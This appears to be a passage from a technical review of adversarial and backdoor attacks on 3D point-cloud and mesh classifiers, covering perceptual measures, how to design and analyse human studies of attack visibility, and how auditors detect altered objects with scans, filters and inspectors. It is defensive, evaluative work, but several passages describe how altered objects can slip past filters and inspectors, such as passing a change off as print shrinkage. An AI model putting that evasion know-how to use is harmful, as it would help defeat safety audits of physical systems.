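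Sen and colleagues also show that a limit on pixel change excludes some changes that people do not notice and allows some that they do. A common L-infinity limit is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. When a small rectangle in a cat photograph was altered, the classifier switched to "lynx" from a change of 20 onwards, already above the limit, but viewers noticed the rectangle only at 35. For a panda, viewers noticed the noise of a standard attack at 4, well within the limit.

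Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested how much damage such a limit permits. They asked 399 people to name what they saw in small pictures, with separate groups seeing unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool a classifier, and pictures altered within a similar limit to mislead people too:

| Limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to mislead people too |
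|---|---|---|---|
| L-0, about 4–5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L-2 of 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the shares of correct answers. A member of the team edited the digits by hand. For the photographs, a program kept SSIM high to preserve the picture and low to mislead people. SSIM evidently carried information that the norm did not, but it also has failures. Swapping the faces of two actors gave an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise to the original gave 0.87. Slightly rotating and shifting a horse gave only 0.36. A small shift in an object's outline in a rendered view may lower SSIM in the same way.

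Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that their recognition test is only a proxy for similarity. They give the example of airport staff looking for people in disguise, where the question is whether someone can tell altered from unaltered cases.

### When the attacker knows the measure

The mesh databases contain ratings of models distorted by compression, noise, smoothing and simplification, none of which is designed to exploit weaknesses in MSDM2 or FMPD. An attack that uses a perceptual measure as a penalty will tend to find shapes that fool the classifier and get a low score on the measure, whether or not they look right to people. For example, an attack that penalised only FMPD could still corrugate a panel. A correlation of 0.8 over 88 models therefore does not show that a measure will match human judgement of a shape that an optimiser chose for its low score.

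Sharif showed groups of people photographs at the same L-2 distance from the originals. One group answered 89% correctly and another 57%, because a program had chosen the pictures for each group differently within the same limit.

Combining measures helps only in part. A benchmark for mesh watermarks limits both MSDM and geometric error, because a large smooth deformation can stay within the MSDM limit. The same two limits would stop an attacker from stretching an object while keeping its surface smooth. But Sharif and colleagues point out that adding conditions doesn't help when one of them is too strict. If a Chamfer limit rules out sliding points along a surface, a change people may not see, the change is still ruled out after a curvature limit is added.

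The models in the databases are also usually more detailed than those in attack papers. They have between 2,000 and 50,000 vertices, while a typical attacked cloud has 1,024 points, too few to record the fine curvature that MSDM2 and FMPD use. A researcher must reconstruct a surface before applying these measures to a point-cloud attack, so the score will include reconstruction errors.

A perceptual measure is still useful as a check if the attack has not optimised against it. For example, a team could limit displacement and tilt during the attack, then score the finished meshes with MSDM2 and inspect those with the worst scores. If the team later adds MSDM2 to the attack's objective, it needs a different check. Measures that use neural networks trained on human ratings need the most care, because adversarial attacks are designed to fool neural networks.

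## Running a human study of an attack

An attacker who optimises against a measure can make the measure's score meaningless, so a claim that people will miss a change has to be tested on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical-world attacks. In 20 of the papers, the attack was supposed to look natural or escape human notice. Eleven of these ran no experiment to support the claim, and five tested it on people, using very different methods.

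### Asking what the object is

The recognition test by Xiao and colleagues, in which people named the object correctly in 99.29% of 3,820 answers, offered only two labels, so a guesser would be right half the time. If people recognise the object in a share $r$ of the trials and guess in the rest, the share of correct answers is

$$p = r + \frac{1-r}{2}$$

With $p = 0.9929$, $r$ is about 98.6%, and about 27 answers were wrong. Five people judged each picture, so these errors could be stray clicks spread over many pictures or could come from as few as six pictures that almost nobody recognised. Counting the errors per picture would distinguish the two cases.

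The totals do not add up. Each participant could do at most 50 trials, a limit the supplement repeats, but 49 people would have to average about 78 trials each to give 3,820 answers. Perhaps the limit applied to each batch of pictures instead of the whole study. The discrepancy hardly threatens a result of 99%, but it matters for the margin of error, because 78 answers from one person carry less information than 78 answers from different people.

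The choice of pictures also made the task easier. Xiao and colleagues had discarded every view in which either of their two classifiers misclassified the unaltered object, and views that are easy for a classifier are probably easy for people too. They then showed people only altered pictures that had fooled the classifiers. People scored 99% on these, so they could hardly have done better on unaltered pictures.

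Other researchers have used interfaces that reduce lucky guesses. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025), participants watched a point cloud rotate for three seconds and then chose among ten object names, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They first had to identify a rotating plant to show that they understood the display. The interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) has ten labels and a "Cannot tell" button, so that lucky guesses are not mistaken for recognition when a picture has lost most of its information. Neither study used reshaped objects, but a test of a shape attack could borrow from both.

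*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) describes a test in which the researchers altered 30 objects once in shape and once in texture, and ten people named each of the 60 results with no time limit. Using the same objects for both attacks prevents differences in how recognisable the objects are from affecting the comparison. Both attacks had the same numerical limit, 32/255, but shape and colour changes of the same numerical size need not be equally visible, so the comparison depends partly on that limit.

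Short views, small pictures and careless participants all lower people's scores. Lower scores count against the attack in a recognition test, so the two-second views make Xiao's result more convincing. In a detection test, lower scores make the attack look better, because people who hurry or click at random will seem unable to see the change.

### Asking which version looks closer

Wen and colleagues ran a preference test of GeoA3. Each trial showed still pictures of the original point cloud and two altered versions, one made by GeoA3 and the other by the earlier attack of Xiang's group. The altered versions appeared in random order, and participants chose the one that looked more like the original. In 1,500 trials by 128 people, with at most 30 trials each, participants chose the GeoA3 version 82.06% of the time.

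If neither altered cloud had looked different from the original, each attack would have won about half the trials. The 82% therefore shows that at least one cloud was visibly different. It is good evidence that people could see the earlier attack's changes, but very weak evidence about whether they could see GeoA3's, since an obvious change can still win against a more obvious one.

The 1,500 trials may also cover few objects. Wen and colleagues made 2,250 altered clouds by attacking 250 objects with nine wrong labels each, but they let up to 50 people see each cloud, so the trials could have covered as few as 30 pairs. Still pictures are another limitation, because a spike that points straight at the viewer looks like any other dot.

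A preference test can also measure something other than what the researchers intend. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents an attack that restyles vehicles in photographs so that a detector misses them. Participants answered two sets of 15 questions, choosing the method whose styling best matched reference areas of the picture, and a separate test covered naturalness. The paper concludes that people found its patterns "more stealthy", but participants never had to look for a car. A car that matches the road is probably harder to spot, and timing how long people take to find it would test this directly.

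### Asking how suspicious an object looks

Some studies, including two of backdoor attacks, ask for a rating instead of a choice. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters part of the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen label to any object with the same alteration. IRBA, a backdoor attack on point clouds, bends shapes smoothly around several anchor points. In its human study, 20 people saw a mix of altered and unaltered clouds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that some had been modified. On ModelNet40, IRBA scored 2.4, an attack that only rotates the object scored 1.9, and one that adds a small ball of points scored 4.9.

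*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) reports a similar study of a newer attack, SPBA. This study also had 20 participants, all with a background in computer science and some knowledge of machine learning and computer vision. Each participant saw ten groups of pictures. Each group showed an unaltered reference object and five altered versions of it, all from several angles.

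| Attack | Mean suspicion (1 to 5) | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| Added ball of points | 4.79 | 0.0041 |
| IRBA | 4.05 | 0.0185 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 3.33 | 0.0053 |
| IBAPC | 2.76 | 0.0015 |
| SPBA | 1.53 | 0.0011 |

IRBA's score rose from 2.4 to 4.05, and the rotation's from 1.9 to 3.33. Showing the original for reference probably explains much of this, since a chair turned by 10 degrees looks like any other chair unless the original is beside it. But the clouds may have differed too, because the Chamfer distance for IRBA is about three and a half times the value its designers reported for ModelNet40. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and the ranking within each study is more reliable than the scores themselves.

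The table also repeats a pattern from the mesh databases. The ball of points ranks third by Chamfer distance, but people found it the most suspicious. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.7, but with only five attacks, a single swap in rank changes it a lot.

Neither study gives a score for unaltered clouds, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether people could distinguish SPBA's clouds from unaltered ones. If people gave unaltered clouds 1.5 on average, SPBA's score of 1.53 would mean that they could not tell the difference, whereas an average of 1.0 would mean that they could.

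### Asking how natural it looks

Li and colleagues included unaltered items in their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which contains 2,688 pictures of vehicles rendered in CARLA, a driving simulator. The pictures cover five attacks, an unaltered vehicle, and a vehicle with ordinary decorative paint. Each of the seven versions appears with two backgrounds, two light levels, eight camera heights, four directions and three distances.

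The 126 participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds on a 16-inch screen about 70 cm away while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 pictures in eight sessions. Each picture received about 15 ratings on average, and at least ten remained after quality checks.

Unaltered simulated vehicles averaged 3.93, while the best-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. Without the unaltered vehicles for comparison, a reader might have taken 2.77 for a middling score, since it is only slightly below the centre of the scale. Li and colleagues list all five attacks, including MeshAdv, as vehicle camouflage, so the ratings probably reflect painted patterns more than altered shapes.

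Viewing conditions mattered nearly as much as the attack. Vehicles looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light, and from certain angles. Choosing the best conditions improved ratings by up to 34.73%, compared with the unaltered vehicles' lead of about 42% over MeshAdv. Conditions could also change how the attacks ranked. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at a distance of 10 m and from some directions. A team that tests its attack from one favorable angle can therefore get a good rating and beat its rivals without obviously cheating.

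People rated a picture as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could get higher naturalness ratings by drawing people's gaze away from the vehicle. But the unnatural appearance may have caused the gaze pattern, since people tend to look longer at something odd.

The ratings can also be used to test image measures. SSIM, the best of the existing measures, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings. A neural network that Li and colleagues trained on the ratings reached 0.75, but its correlation fell to 0.43 on 504 photographs of the real world. A network trained on one set of ratings is therefore a poor substitute for asking people to rate a new kind of picture.

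In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated the naturalness of traffic signs that an attack had altered to look worn or damaged. Seventeen had a background in computer vision. The researchers hid which method had made each picture, showed the pictures in random order and set no time limit. A statistical test gave strong evidence that the four methods differed ($p = 1.35\times10^{-15}$). The paper also claims that the signs came close to real ones in perceived realism, but a small $p$ shows only that at least one method differs from the others. To show that two methods are nearly the same, the researchers would have to estimate the gap between them and its margin of error.

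### Designing a detection test

The simplest detection test shows the altered and original objects side by side, or one after the other, and asks which was altered. Random guessing gives an average score of 50%. The other kind of test shows one object at a time and asks whether it was altered, which is closer to the situation of a guard or buyer who has never seen the original.

In the second version, no participant should see the same object both altered and unaltered, because they could compare one with their memory of the other. Half the participants can see chair A altered and chair B unaltered, and the other half the reverse. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a study of pixel attacks in which each of 330 participants judged 50 pictures. These were ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and four with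 increasingly large changes. A participant who remembered earlier versions of a photograph could compare them.

The same study gave participants good instructions. It showed them an unaltered picture next to a strongly altered one and told them to decide whether each picture had been perturbed. It then showed them a second pair with the smallest change in the study, so that they knew how subtle an alteration could be. In Ostrovsky's experiment, people who did not know that the light mattered did no better than guessing, so a test that doesn't mention the attack may measure only whether people were looking for it. A team can run two groups, one that knows the kind of attack, to represent an inspector, and one that does not, to represent a passer-by.

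Unaltered controls need the same processing as the altered objects. Xiao and colleagues increased the number of triangles in their meshes before attacking them. If a control kept its original coarse mesh, people could spot the altered object by its finer facets without noticing the attack. Controls should also go through any surface reconstruction or 3D printing that the altered objects went through.

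The picture should cover the same visual angle as the object would in reality. An object 2 m across seen from 20 m covers the same angle as a 7 cm picture on a screen 70 cm away. On the screen that Li and colleagues used, 7 cm is about 520 pixels, so a 2 mm dent in the object's outline would shift it by about half a pixel. Unless the renderer blends colours properly at the edges, the dent will either vanish or appear as a jump of a whole pixel. Picture size is difficult to control outside a laboratory because online participants sit at unknown distances from unknown screens.

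People judge a shape differently when it moves, so a test of a physical object should at least rotate it under a fixed lamp. Letting participants turn the object themselves, with no time limit, would be a stricter test. A limit of two or three seconds suits a claim about drivers or people walking past, but there should be no limit if the claim is about inspectors.

Lastly, the test needs some changes that nobody paying attention could miss. A participant who clicks at random scores 50%, the same as if the attack were invisible. If attentive people are right 65% of the time and a fifth of participants click at random, the average falls to 62%. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a test with this safeguard. Its pictures were altered to disturb the responses of neurons in a visual area of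 the brain, not to fool a classifier. Fifty people did about 138,000 trials in total, including easy "catch" trials on which anyone paying attention should do much better than 50%. For the smallest change, people were right 51% of the time. The altered picture came first as often as second, so favoring the first picture could not raise anyone's score.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

When people judge one object at a time, the share of altered objects they catch is not enough to tell whether they can see the changes, because someone who calls everything altered would catch them all. In the study with five versions of each photograph, that person would also be right 80% of the time, since four of every five pictures were altered.

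Researchers therefore need two rates. The hit rate is the share of altered objects that people call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered objects that they call altered. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) shows why the false-alarm rate matters. Its attacks change what a software agent observes and are meant to keep the sequence of observations statistically plausible. Ten people watched videos of the agent's system and said whether each matched the system in an introductory video. They rejected 32.4% of the videos with an illusory attack and 34.2% of the videos with no attack, so the 32.4% is not evidence that they could detect the attack. They rejected more than 80% of the videos with two older attacks.

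The sensitivity index, d-prime, combines the two rates. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) gives the usual formula:

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$Z$ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A $d'$ of 0 means that people cannot tell altered from unaltered objects. The illusory attack has a $d'$ of about −0.05. One of the older attacks, which people rejected 81.4% of the time, has a $d'$ of about 1.3.

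The measure $d'$ separates how well people see a change from how readily they call an object altered. Suppose one group of participants flags 60% of the altered objects and 30% of the unaltered ones, while a more cautious group flags 40% and 15%. The first group catches 50% more attacks, but $d'$ is 0.78 for both, so they see the change equally well. A paper that reported only the hit rate could make its attack look much harder to notice by recruiting cautious people or by telling participants that alterations are rare.

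If people catch every altered object, $Z$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one trial:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{0.5 + \text{hits}}{1 + \text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. Someone who sorts 20 altered and 20 unaltered objects perfectly then has a hit rate of 97.6%, a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, and a $d'$ of about 4.

Under the standard model of detection, $d'$ also converts into a score on the side-by-side test. People with a $d'$ of 0.78 would choose the altered object from a pair about 71% of the time, and the just noticeable difference (75% correct) corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.95. This lets us compare studies with different designs, as long as the viewers had similar information.

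### How many answers are enough

Suppose that people pick the altered object in 106 of 200 two-choice trials, which is 53%. The 95% interval is

$$0.53 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.53\times0.47}{200}}$$

or about 46% to 60%. A researcher may be tempted to write that people did not do significantly better than chance, and that the attack is therefore imperceptible. But the data are also consistent with 60%, which is what people would score if they clearly saw the change in a fifth of the trials and guessed in the rest.

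A small study can easily produce a result that is "not significantly different from chance". With 50 trials, even 31 correct answers (62%) would not differ significantly from guessing. *Illusory Attacks* has this problem, since its test on ten people could not reject the hypothesis that they treated attacked and normal videos alike. Its printed errors do not help in judging how precise the rates are, because they probably come from a mistake in the calculation. Each error is a third of the rate beside it, from 34.2 ± 11.4 to 96.3 ± 32.1, but the error on a rate should shrink as the rate approaches 100%.

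For a margin of error $m$ around 50%, the number of independent trials is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\times0.25}{m^2}$$

A margin of 5 points needs about 384 trials. The table gives the interval when people score exactly 50%, and the largest share of trials in which they might still have seen the change:

| Independent trials | 95% interval | Change seen in up to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 28% of trials |
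| 200 | 43% to 57% | 14% |
| 384 | 45% to 55% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 6% |
| 9,604 | 49% to 51% | 2% |

No number of trials can prove that a change is invisible, but a team can decide before the study on the highest detection rate it would count as unnoticed, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 55%, 384 trials are too few, because even when nobody can see the change, the score lands above 50% by chance about half the time, and the interval then extends past 55%. For an invisible change to pass the check four times in five, the study needs about 785 trials.

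Judging one object at a time takes more answers than a side-by-side test to reach the same precision. With 200 altered and 200 unaltered objects and a measured $d'$ of 0, the interval for $d'$ runs from about −0.25 to 0.25. The upper end corresponds to 57% correct on the side-by-side test, compared with an upper end of 55% for 400 side-by-side trials.

An average score can also hide a few obvious failures. People would score 53% if they always spotted the change on 6 objects in 100 and guessed on the other 94, but they could also score 53% if the change were faintly visible on all 100. To tell these cases apart, the study needs enough viewers for each object. If 20 viewers guess on each object, 15 or more will be right on about 2 objects in 100, so a higher count suggests real failures. The team can show those objects to new viewers to find out which changes people can see.

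### Repeated answers from the same people

The formula for $n$ assumes that every answer is independent, but a person with sharp eyes will do well on many trials and one who is bored will do badly on many. If each person gives $k$ answers, and answers from the same person have a correlation $\rho$, the useful number of answers is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If 16 people do 24 trials each and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 384 trials are equivalent to about 116 independent answers, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to 9. Bringing it back to 5 points would take about 53 people doing 24 trials each. Adding trials per person helps much less, because at this correlation 16 people can't provide more than the equivalent of 160 independent answers, however many trials they do.

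In the GeoA3 study, each person did about 12 trials on average. With the same assumed correlation, the 1,500 answers are equivalent to about 720 independent ones, and the margin of error around 82% grows from about 2 percentage points to 3. The result still holds easily, but a claim that people score 50% would be more vulnerable because it depends entirely on the width of the interval.

Answers about the same object are also correlated, so 1,500 answers about only 30 pairs of clouds give good evidence about those pairs but much weaker evidence about the attack in general. Xiao's test is better in this respect because it collected five answers for each of about 764 pictures. The backdoor study with the reference clouds collected 200 ratings per attack, but from only ten groups of objects.

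A simple way to account for this is to score each person and calculate the confidence interval from the spread of those scores. A better way is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly redraws both the participants and the objects at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results then includes the differences between people and between objects. Researchers can also fit a statistical model with a separate term for each person and each object.

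### Showing only the attacks that worked

Xiao's and Wen's teams both showed people only the altered objects that had fooled the classifier. This selection made little difference in their studies because nearly every attack had succeeded, but it matters more for weaker attacks. For example, when Xiao and colleagues redrew their shapes in the more realistic renderer, only about 60% still fooled the classifiers.

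Suppose an attack on 100 objects fools the classifier on 60, and people fail to notice the change on 50 of those. A study of only the successes would find that 83% went unnoticed, but only 50% of all the attacks both fooled the classifier and went unnoticed. If the attack strictly limits the size of the change, the 40 failures are the objects that needed the largest changes, so a study of only the successes may leave out the objects whose changes people would have noticed.

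Which figure to use depends on the attacker. An attacker who can test many objects on a copy of the classifier would use the least noticeable one that fools it, so even 83% understates what this attacker could do. An attacker who must alter one particular machine part has no such choice, so 50% is the better estimate. A paper can report both figures if it shows people a random sample of all the attempts and records, for each object, whether the classifier erred and how many people noticed the change.

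## Inspecting an object or a scene as a safety auditor

Participants in a human study usually see pictures for a few seconds. A safety auditor may have a whole day to inspect the object itself, with its design file and a 3D scanner, and may have a reason to be suspicious. The auditor can also ask the more precise question of whether the object matches its design.

### Comparing a scan with the design

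The auditor first scans the object from enough sides to cover its surface. The scanner records points in its own coordinates, so a program has to turn and shift the scan until it fits the design. The usual method is called iterative closest point. For each scanned point $q_i$ it finds the closest place $s_i$ on the design surface, and then finds the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|Rq_i + t - s_i\|_2^2$$

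It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The deviation at each point is then

$$e_i = (Rq_i + t - s_i)\cdot n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the design's surface normal at $s_i$. A positive value means extra material and a negative value means missing material. Colouring the surface by $e_i$ gives a deviation map. These distances run to the design surface itself, so they avoid the sampling floor that swamps small Chamfer distances.

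The fit can hide part of a change. Suppose a fifth of a flat panel, in the middle, stands 2 mm too high. The best fit moves the whole scan back by 0.4 mm, so the map shows 1.6 mm there and −0.4 mm everywhere else. Aligning the scan on a few features that the attacker had no reason to alter, such as bolt holes, avoids this. The program should also not rescale the scan, because a 1% swelling would then vanish from the map.

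Comparing an object with its design file assumes that the file is trustworthy. If the attacker changed the file before anyone made the object, the two will match. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the file that the attacker could not reach.

### Would a 2 mm change stand out?

A good hand-held scanner is accurate to about 0.1 mm over a metre, so it can easily measure a change of 2 mm on an object 1 m long. Manufacturing errors are usually larger than the scanner's error. In the table, the machining figures are the general tolerances in the international standard ISO 2768, and the printing figures are typical of the guides that printing services publish.

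| Process | Usual error over 1 m | Size of a 2 mm change relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Machining, "medium" class | 0.8 mm | 2.5 times |
| Industrial plastic printing (0.15%) | 1.5 mm | 1.3 times |
| Machining, "coarse" class | 2 mm | equal |
| Desktop plastic printing (0.5%) | 5 mm | 0.4 times |

A 2 mm change would stand out on a carefully machined part but disappear on a desktop print if the auditor compared it only with the error over the full length. A print that shrinks by 0.5% loses 5 mm over a metre but only 0.25 mm over any 5 cm. Even if we allow a desktop printer a local error of 0.5 mm, a bump 2 mm high and 5 cm wide is four times as large. The auditor can reveal the bump by fitting the scan to the design again in small windows, which removes the gradual drift. An attacker who spread the 2 mm smoothly over the whole length could still pass it off as shrinkage.

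Adversarial changes are harder to detect on small objects. Classifiers usually receive objects rescaled to a standard size, so only proportions affect them, but printers and scanners have errors in millimetres. The same proportional change on a mug 10 cm across is 0.2 mm, which is less than a desktop printer's error and only twice the scanner's. Many published attacks make much larger changes. The best version of Tang and colleagues' attack would move points on the mug by up to 3 mm, which a deviation map would show clearly.

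### Patterns that wear and printing do not leave

A deviation within tolerance can still look wrong if it doesn't resemble the marks left by manufacturing or wear. 3D printers leave steps at regular heights, and cooling plastic tends to lift at the corners. Wear removes material, mostly from edges, handles and places where parts rub together. The KNN attack in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models* (Tsai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) mostly adds material instead, because it cancels movements into the object, where points would drop out of the reconstructed surface. Xiao's attack moved vertices most near sharply curved regions, where wear also occurs, but only on the side close to the camera.

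Other copies of the same product are a useful control. If every copy has the same deviation, the cause is probably the manufacturing process, or a design file that someone altered before production. If only one copy has it, that copy needs a closer look.

The auditor should also compare surface normals with the design, though a scanner may be worse than the eye at detecting changes in them. The fine ripple from the earlier examples would be 0.1 mm high on the mug, with crests 1 mm apart. If the scanned points are 0.2 mm apart and each has a random error of 0.05 mm, the slope between two neighbours is uncertain by about 20 degrees, while the ripple's steepest slope is 32 degrees. Averaging over a square centimetre removes the noise but also the ripple. A lamp held low beside the mug would probably show the ripple at once.

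The long ripple, with crests 5 cm apart, is the reverse case. It tilts the surface by at most 0.7 degrees, which few people would notice, but the scan can detect it because a plane fitted to all the points in a square centimetre has a random tilt error of only a few hundredths of a degree. An auditor should therefore compute normals and curvature over several window sizes, and also look at the object under a low lamp.

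### Which attacks survive printing and scanning

Three teams printed altered objects, scanned them and gave the scans to a classifier:

| Attack | Printer | Objects | Still fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN attack | FlashForge Creator Pro | 10 | 7 |
| GeoA3 | UnionTech Lite600HD | 15 | 11 |
| Miao and colleagues | Stratsys J850 Prime | 50 | 80.12% |

The GeoA3 result looks better than it is because Wen and colleagues picked the 15 objects from attacks that had worked after a program reconstructed the surface and sampled it again, and only 19.65% of attacks had. If 11 in 15 of those survive printing, about 14% of all attempts would. With 15 objects, their true survival rate could also be anywhere from about 48% to 89%.

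*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* took its objects at random from the rotation experiment, where the digital success rate was 82.50%, so printing and scanning lowered this attack's success rate very little. Another 50 objects came from an older method, which optimises a shape against random rotations instead of the most harmful ones, and 72.36% of those still worked. The difference between the two methods is about four objects in 50, which could easily be due to chance. The rates are not multiples of 2%, so each object was presumably counted more than once, perhaps through repeated samples of its scan.

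Tsai and colleagues' attack failed on complicated objects, whose scans lost most of their points, and on bowls and cups, whose insides the scanner could not capture. An auditor's scanner would have the same limits. Their untargeted attack on cars succeeded 95.31% of the time against one version of PointNet++ when they sampled the reconstructed surface at the points closest to the attacked ones, but only 18.12% of the time when they sampled it at random. Because the result depends on the sampling, an auditor can classify many random samples of the same scan and check whether the label changes.

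Miao and colleagues argue that dense bumps and self-intersecting surfaces disturb the scanner, whereas their smoother shapes scan correctly. An accurate scan helps the attack reach the classifier, but it also makes the altered shape appear accurately in an auditor's deviation map. A shape that survives scanning is therefore hard to hide from a comparison with the design, unless the change is within manufacturing tolerance.

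### Filtering the points

An attacker may also alter the points after the scan. This leaves the object itself unchanged, so a deviation map of it shows nothing. If the auditor still has the recorded point cloud, the simplest check is to compare it with a new scan of the object. If the object is no longer available, the auditor can only apply filters to the recorded points.

Statistical outlier removal computes the average distance $d_i$ from each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. It deletes the point if

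$$d_i > \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the cloud, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the filter is. Wen and colleagues deleted a set share of the points instead, and measured how often each attack still produced the label it wanted from PointNet:

| Attack | No points removed | 1% removed | 5% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
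| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.49% |
| A gradient attack by Liu, Yu and Su | 100% | 0.63% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| KNN attack | 100% | 23.84% | 14.50% | 8.12% |
| GeoA3 | 100% | 83.47% | 52.61% | 11.71% |

Removing 1% of 1,024 points takes away only ten, so the attack by Xiang's group must depend on a few outliers. GeoA3 still works after the removal because its penalties discourage outliers. Without the Hausdorff term, its success rate after 1% removal fell to 24.51%, and without the curvature term to 53.85%. These rates count only attacks that produce one particular wrong label, so a failed attack may still make the classifier give a different wrong answer.

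A filter protects the classifier but does not show the auditor whether anyone altered the point cloud. The auditor could treat a label that changes after filtering as a sign of tampering. Removing 1% of the points would change the label for almost all of Xiang's attacks and about one in six of GeoA3's. The usefulness of this check would also depend on how often filtering changed the labels of unaltered clouds.

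An attacker who knows about the filter can design the attack to evade it. Tsai and colleagues penalise points whose distance to their neighbours is unusually large, which is almost exactly what outlier removal measures. When any wrong label counted as a success, their attack succeeded at least 98% of the time at all 30 filter settings they tried, compared with 95.31% without a filter. The KNN attack does much worse in Wen's table, but Wen's team ran it on a different classifier and required it to produce a particular label. Stricter filter settings also reduce accuracy on unaltered objects, which falls below 80% with $k=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$.

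Tsai and colleagues also tried a test that flags altered point clouds instead of repairing them. It adds random noise to copies of the cloud and measures how much the classifier's confidence varies between copies, on the theory that an adversarial label is less stable. Of the seven printed objects that had fooled the classifier, the test caught two when it wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered objects, and four when it wrongly flagged 10%. If one object in 1,000 were altered, the test would raise about 175 false alarms at the 5% setting for each altered object it caught.

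### Traces in the high frequencies

*PWAVEP* (ACM Web Conference, April 2026) describes a more elaborate filter of the same name. The filter links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the coordinates as signals on this network, so a quick change from neighbour to neighbour counts as high frequency. It uses graph wavelets, which are small localised wave patterns, to measure this change around each point. It then ranks the points by how strongly their high-frequency part affects the classifier and by how unusual their spacing is. It deletes the top 1% and removes one band of high-frequency change from the next 9%.

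The argument for this design is that a Chamfer limit restricts a perturbation's total energy, whatever its frequency. Another common measure, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other, and it is smaller for high-frequency changes. An attacker who wants low scores on both should therefore concentrate the change in high frequencies. In a test with equal energy in each of ten frequency bands, the Chamfer distance hardly varied and the earth mover's distance fell as the frequency rose.

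The paper concludes that high-frequency changes are less noticeable, but it relies on the earth mover's distance and example pictures, without ratings from viewers. On a solid object, however, a fine ripple can be much easier to see than a long one.

The filter works well on existing attacks. The table gives PointNet's accuracy on altered objects from ModelNet40:

| Attack | No filter | Outlier removal | PWAVEP |
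|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 0% | 75.45% | 83.77% |
| GeoA3 | 0% | 62.25% | 80.24% |
| HiT-ADV | 5.33% | 59.61% | 66.49% |

On unaltered objects the filter lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that attacks with small geometric distances can leave traces that a program can find without the original. The evidence is weaker for attacks that make broad changes. Of the five attacks, HiT-ADV, which makes smooth bumps, left classifiers with the lowest accuracy after filtering in seven of the eight combinations of classifier and dataset. All five attacks are older than the filter, so none was designed to avoid it.

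A filter can restore the correct label without restoring the object's original shape. For the SI-ADV attack on DGCNN, the filter raised accuracy from 0.18% to 74.45%, but the Chamfer distance to the original object only fell from 0.00152 to 0.00143, so most of the alteration remained. An organisation that filters every input and keeps no record could therefore use an altered object for years without finding out.

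### How often human inspectors miss defects

Somebody still has to look at the deviation map, or at the object if there is no scanner. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, summarises research on inspection in factories, airports and nuclear weapons plants. Most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, and misses are much more common than false alarms. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks come close to one error in 1,000. Drury describes auditing itself as inspection applied to systems, so an auditor should expect similar problems.

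Inspectors miss some defects more often than others. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) reports that no defect is caught by every inspector, and that detection changes over time. In the study's own experiment, working inspectors trained to 90% accuracy examined 100 small foil tabs from nuclear weapons components, taking about a minute per tab. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others.

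Adding a second inspector helps less when some defects are harder to spot than others. Suppose each inspector catches 90% of easy defects and 10% of hard ones, and half the defects are of each type. One inspector catches 50% overall. If all defects were equally hard, a second independent inspector would raise this to 75%. With these two types, the pair catches 99% of the easy defects and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. An attacker trying to go unnoticed will aim for the hard type.

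Rare alterations are even harder to catch. See and colleagues note that human detection becomes ineffective when only one item in a million is defective. At a minute per item, an inspector would work full time for about eight years to see one such defect, and could then miss it. Even if one object in 1,000 were altered, an auditor who misses 25% of altered objects would have to examine about 4,000 random objects for a 95% chance of catching at least one. A tip about a particular supplier or delivery helps far more than a larger random sample.

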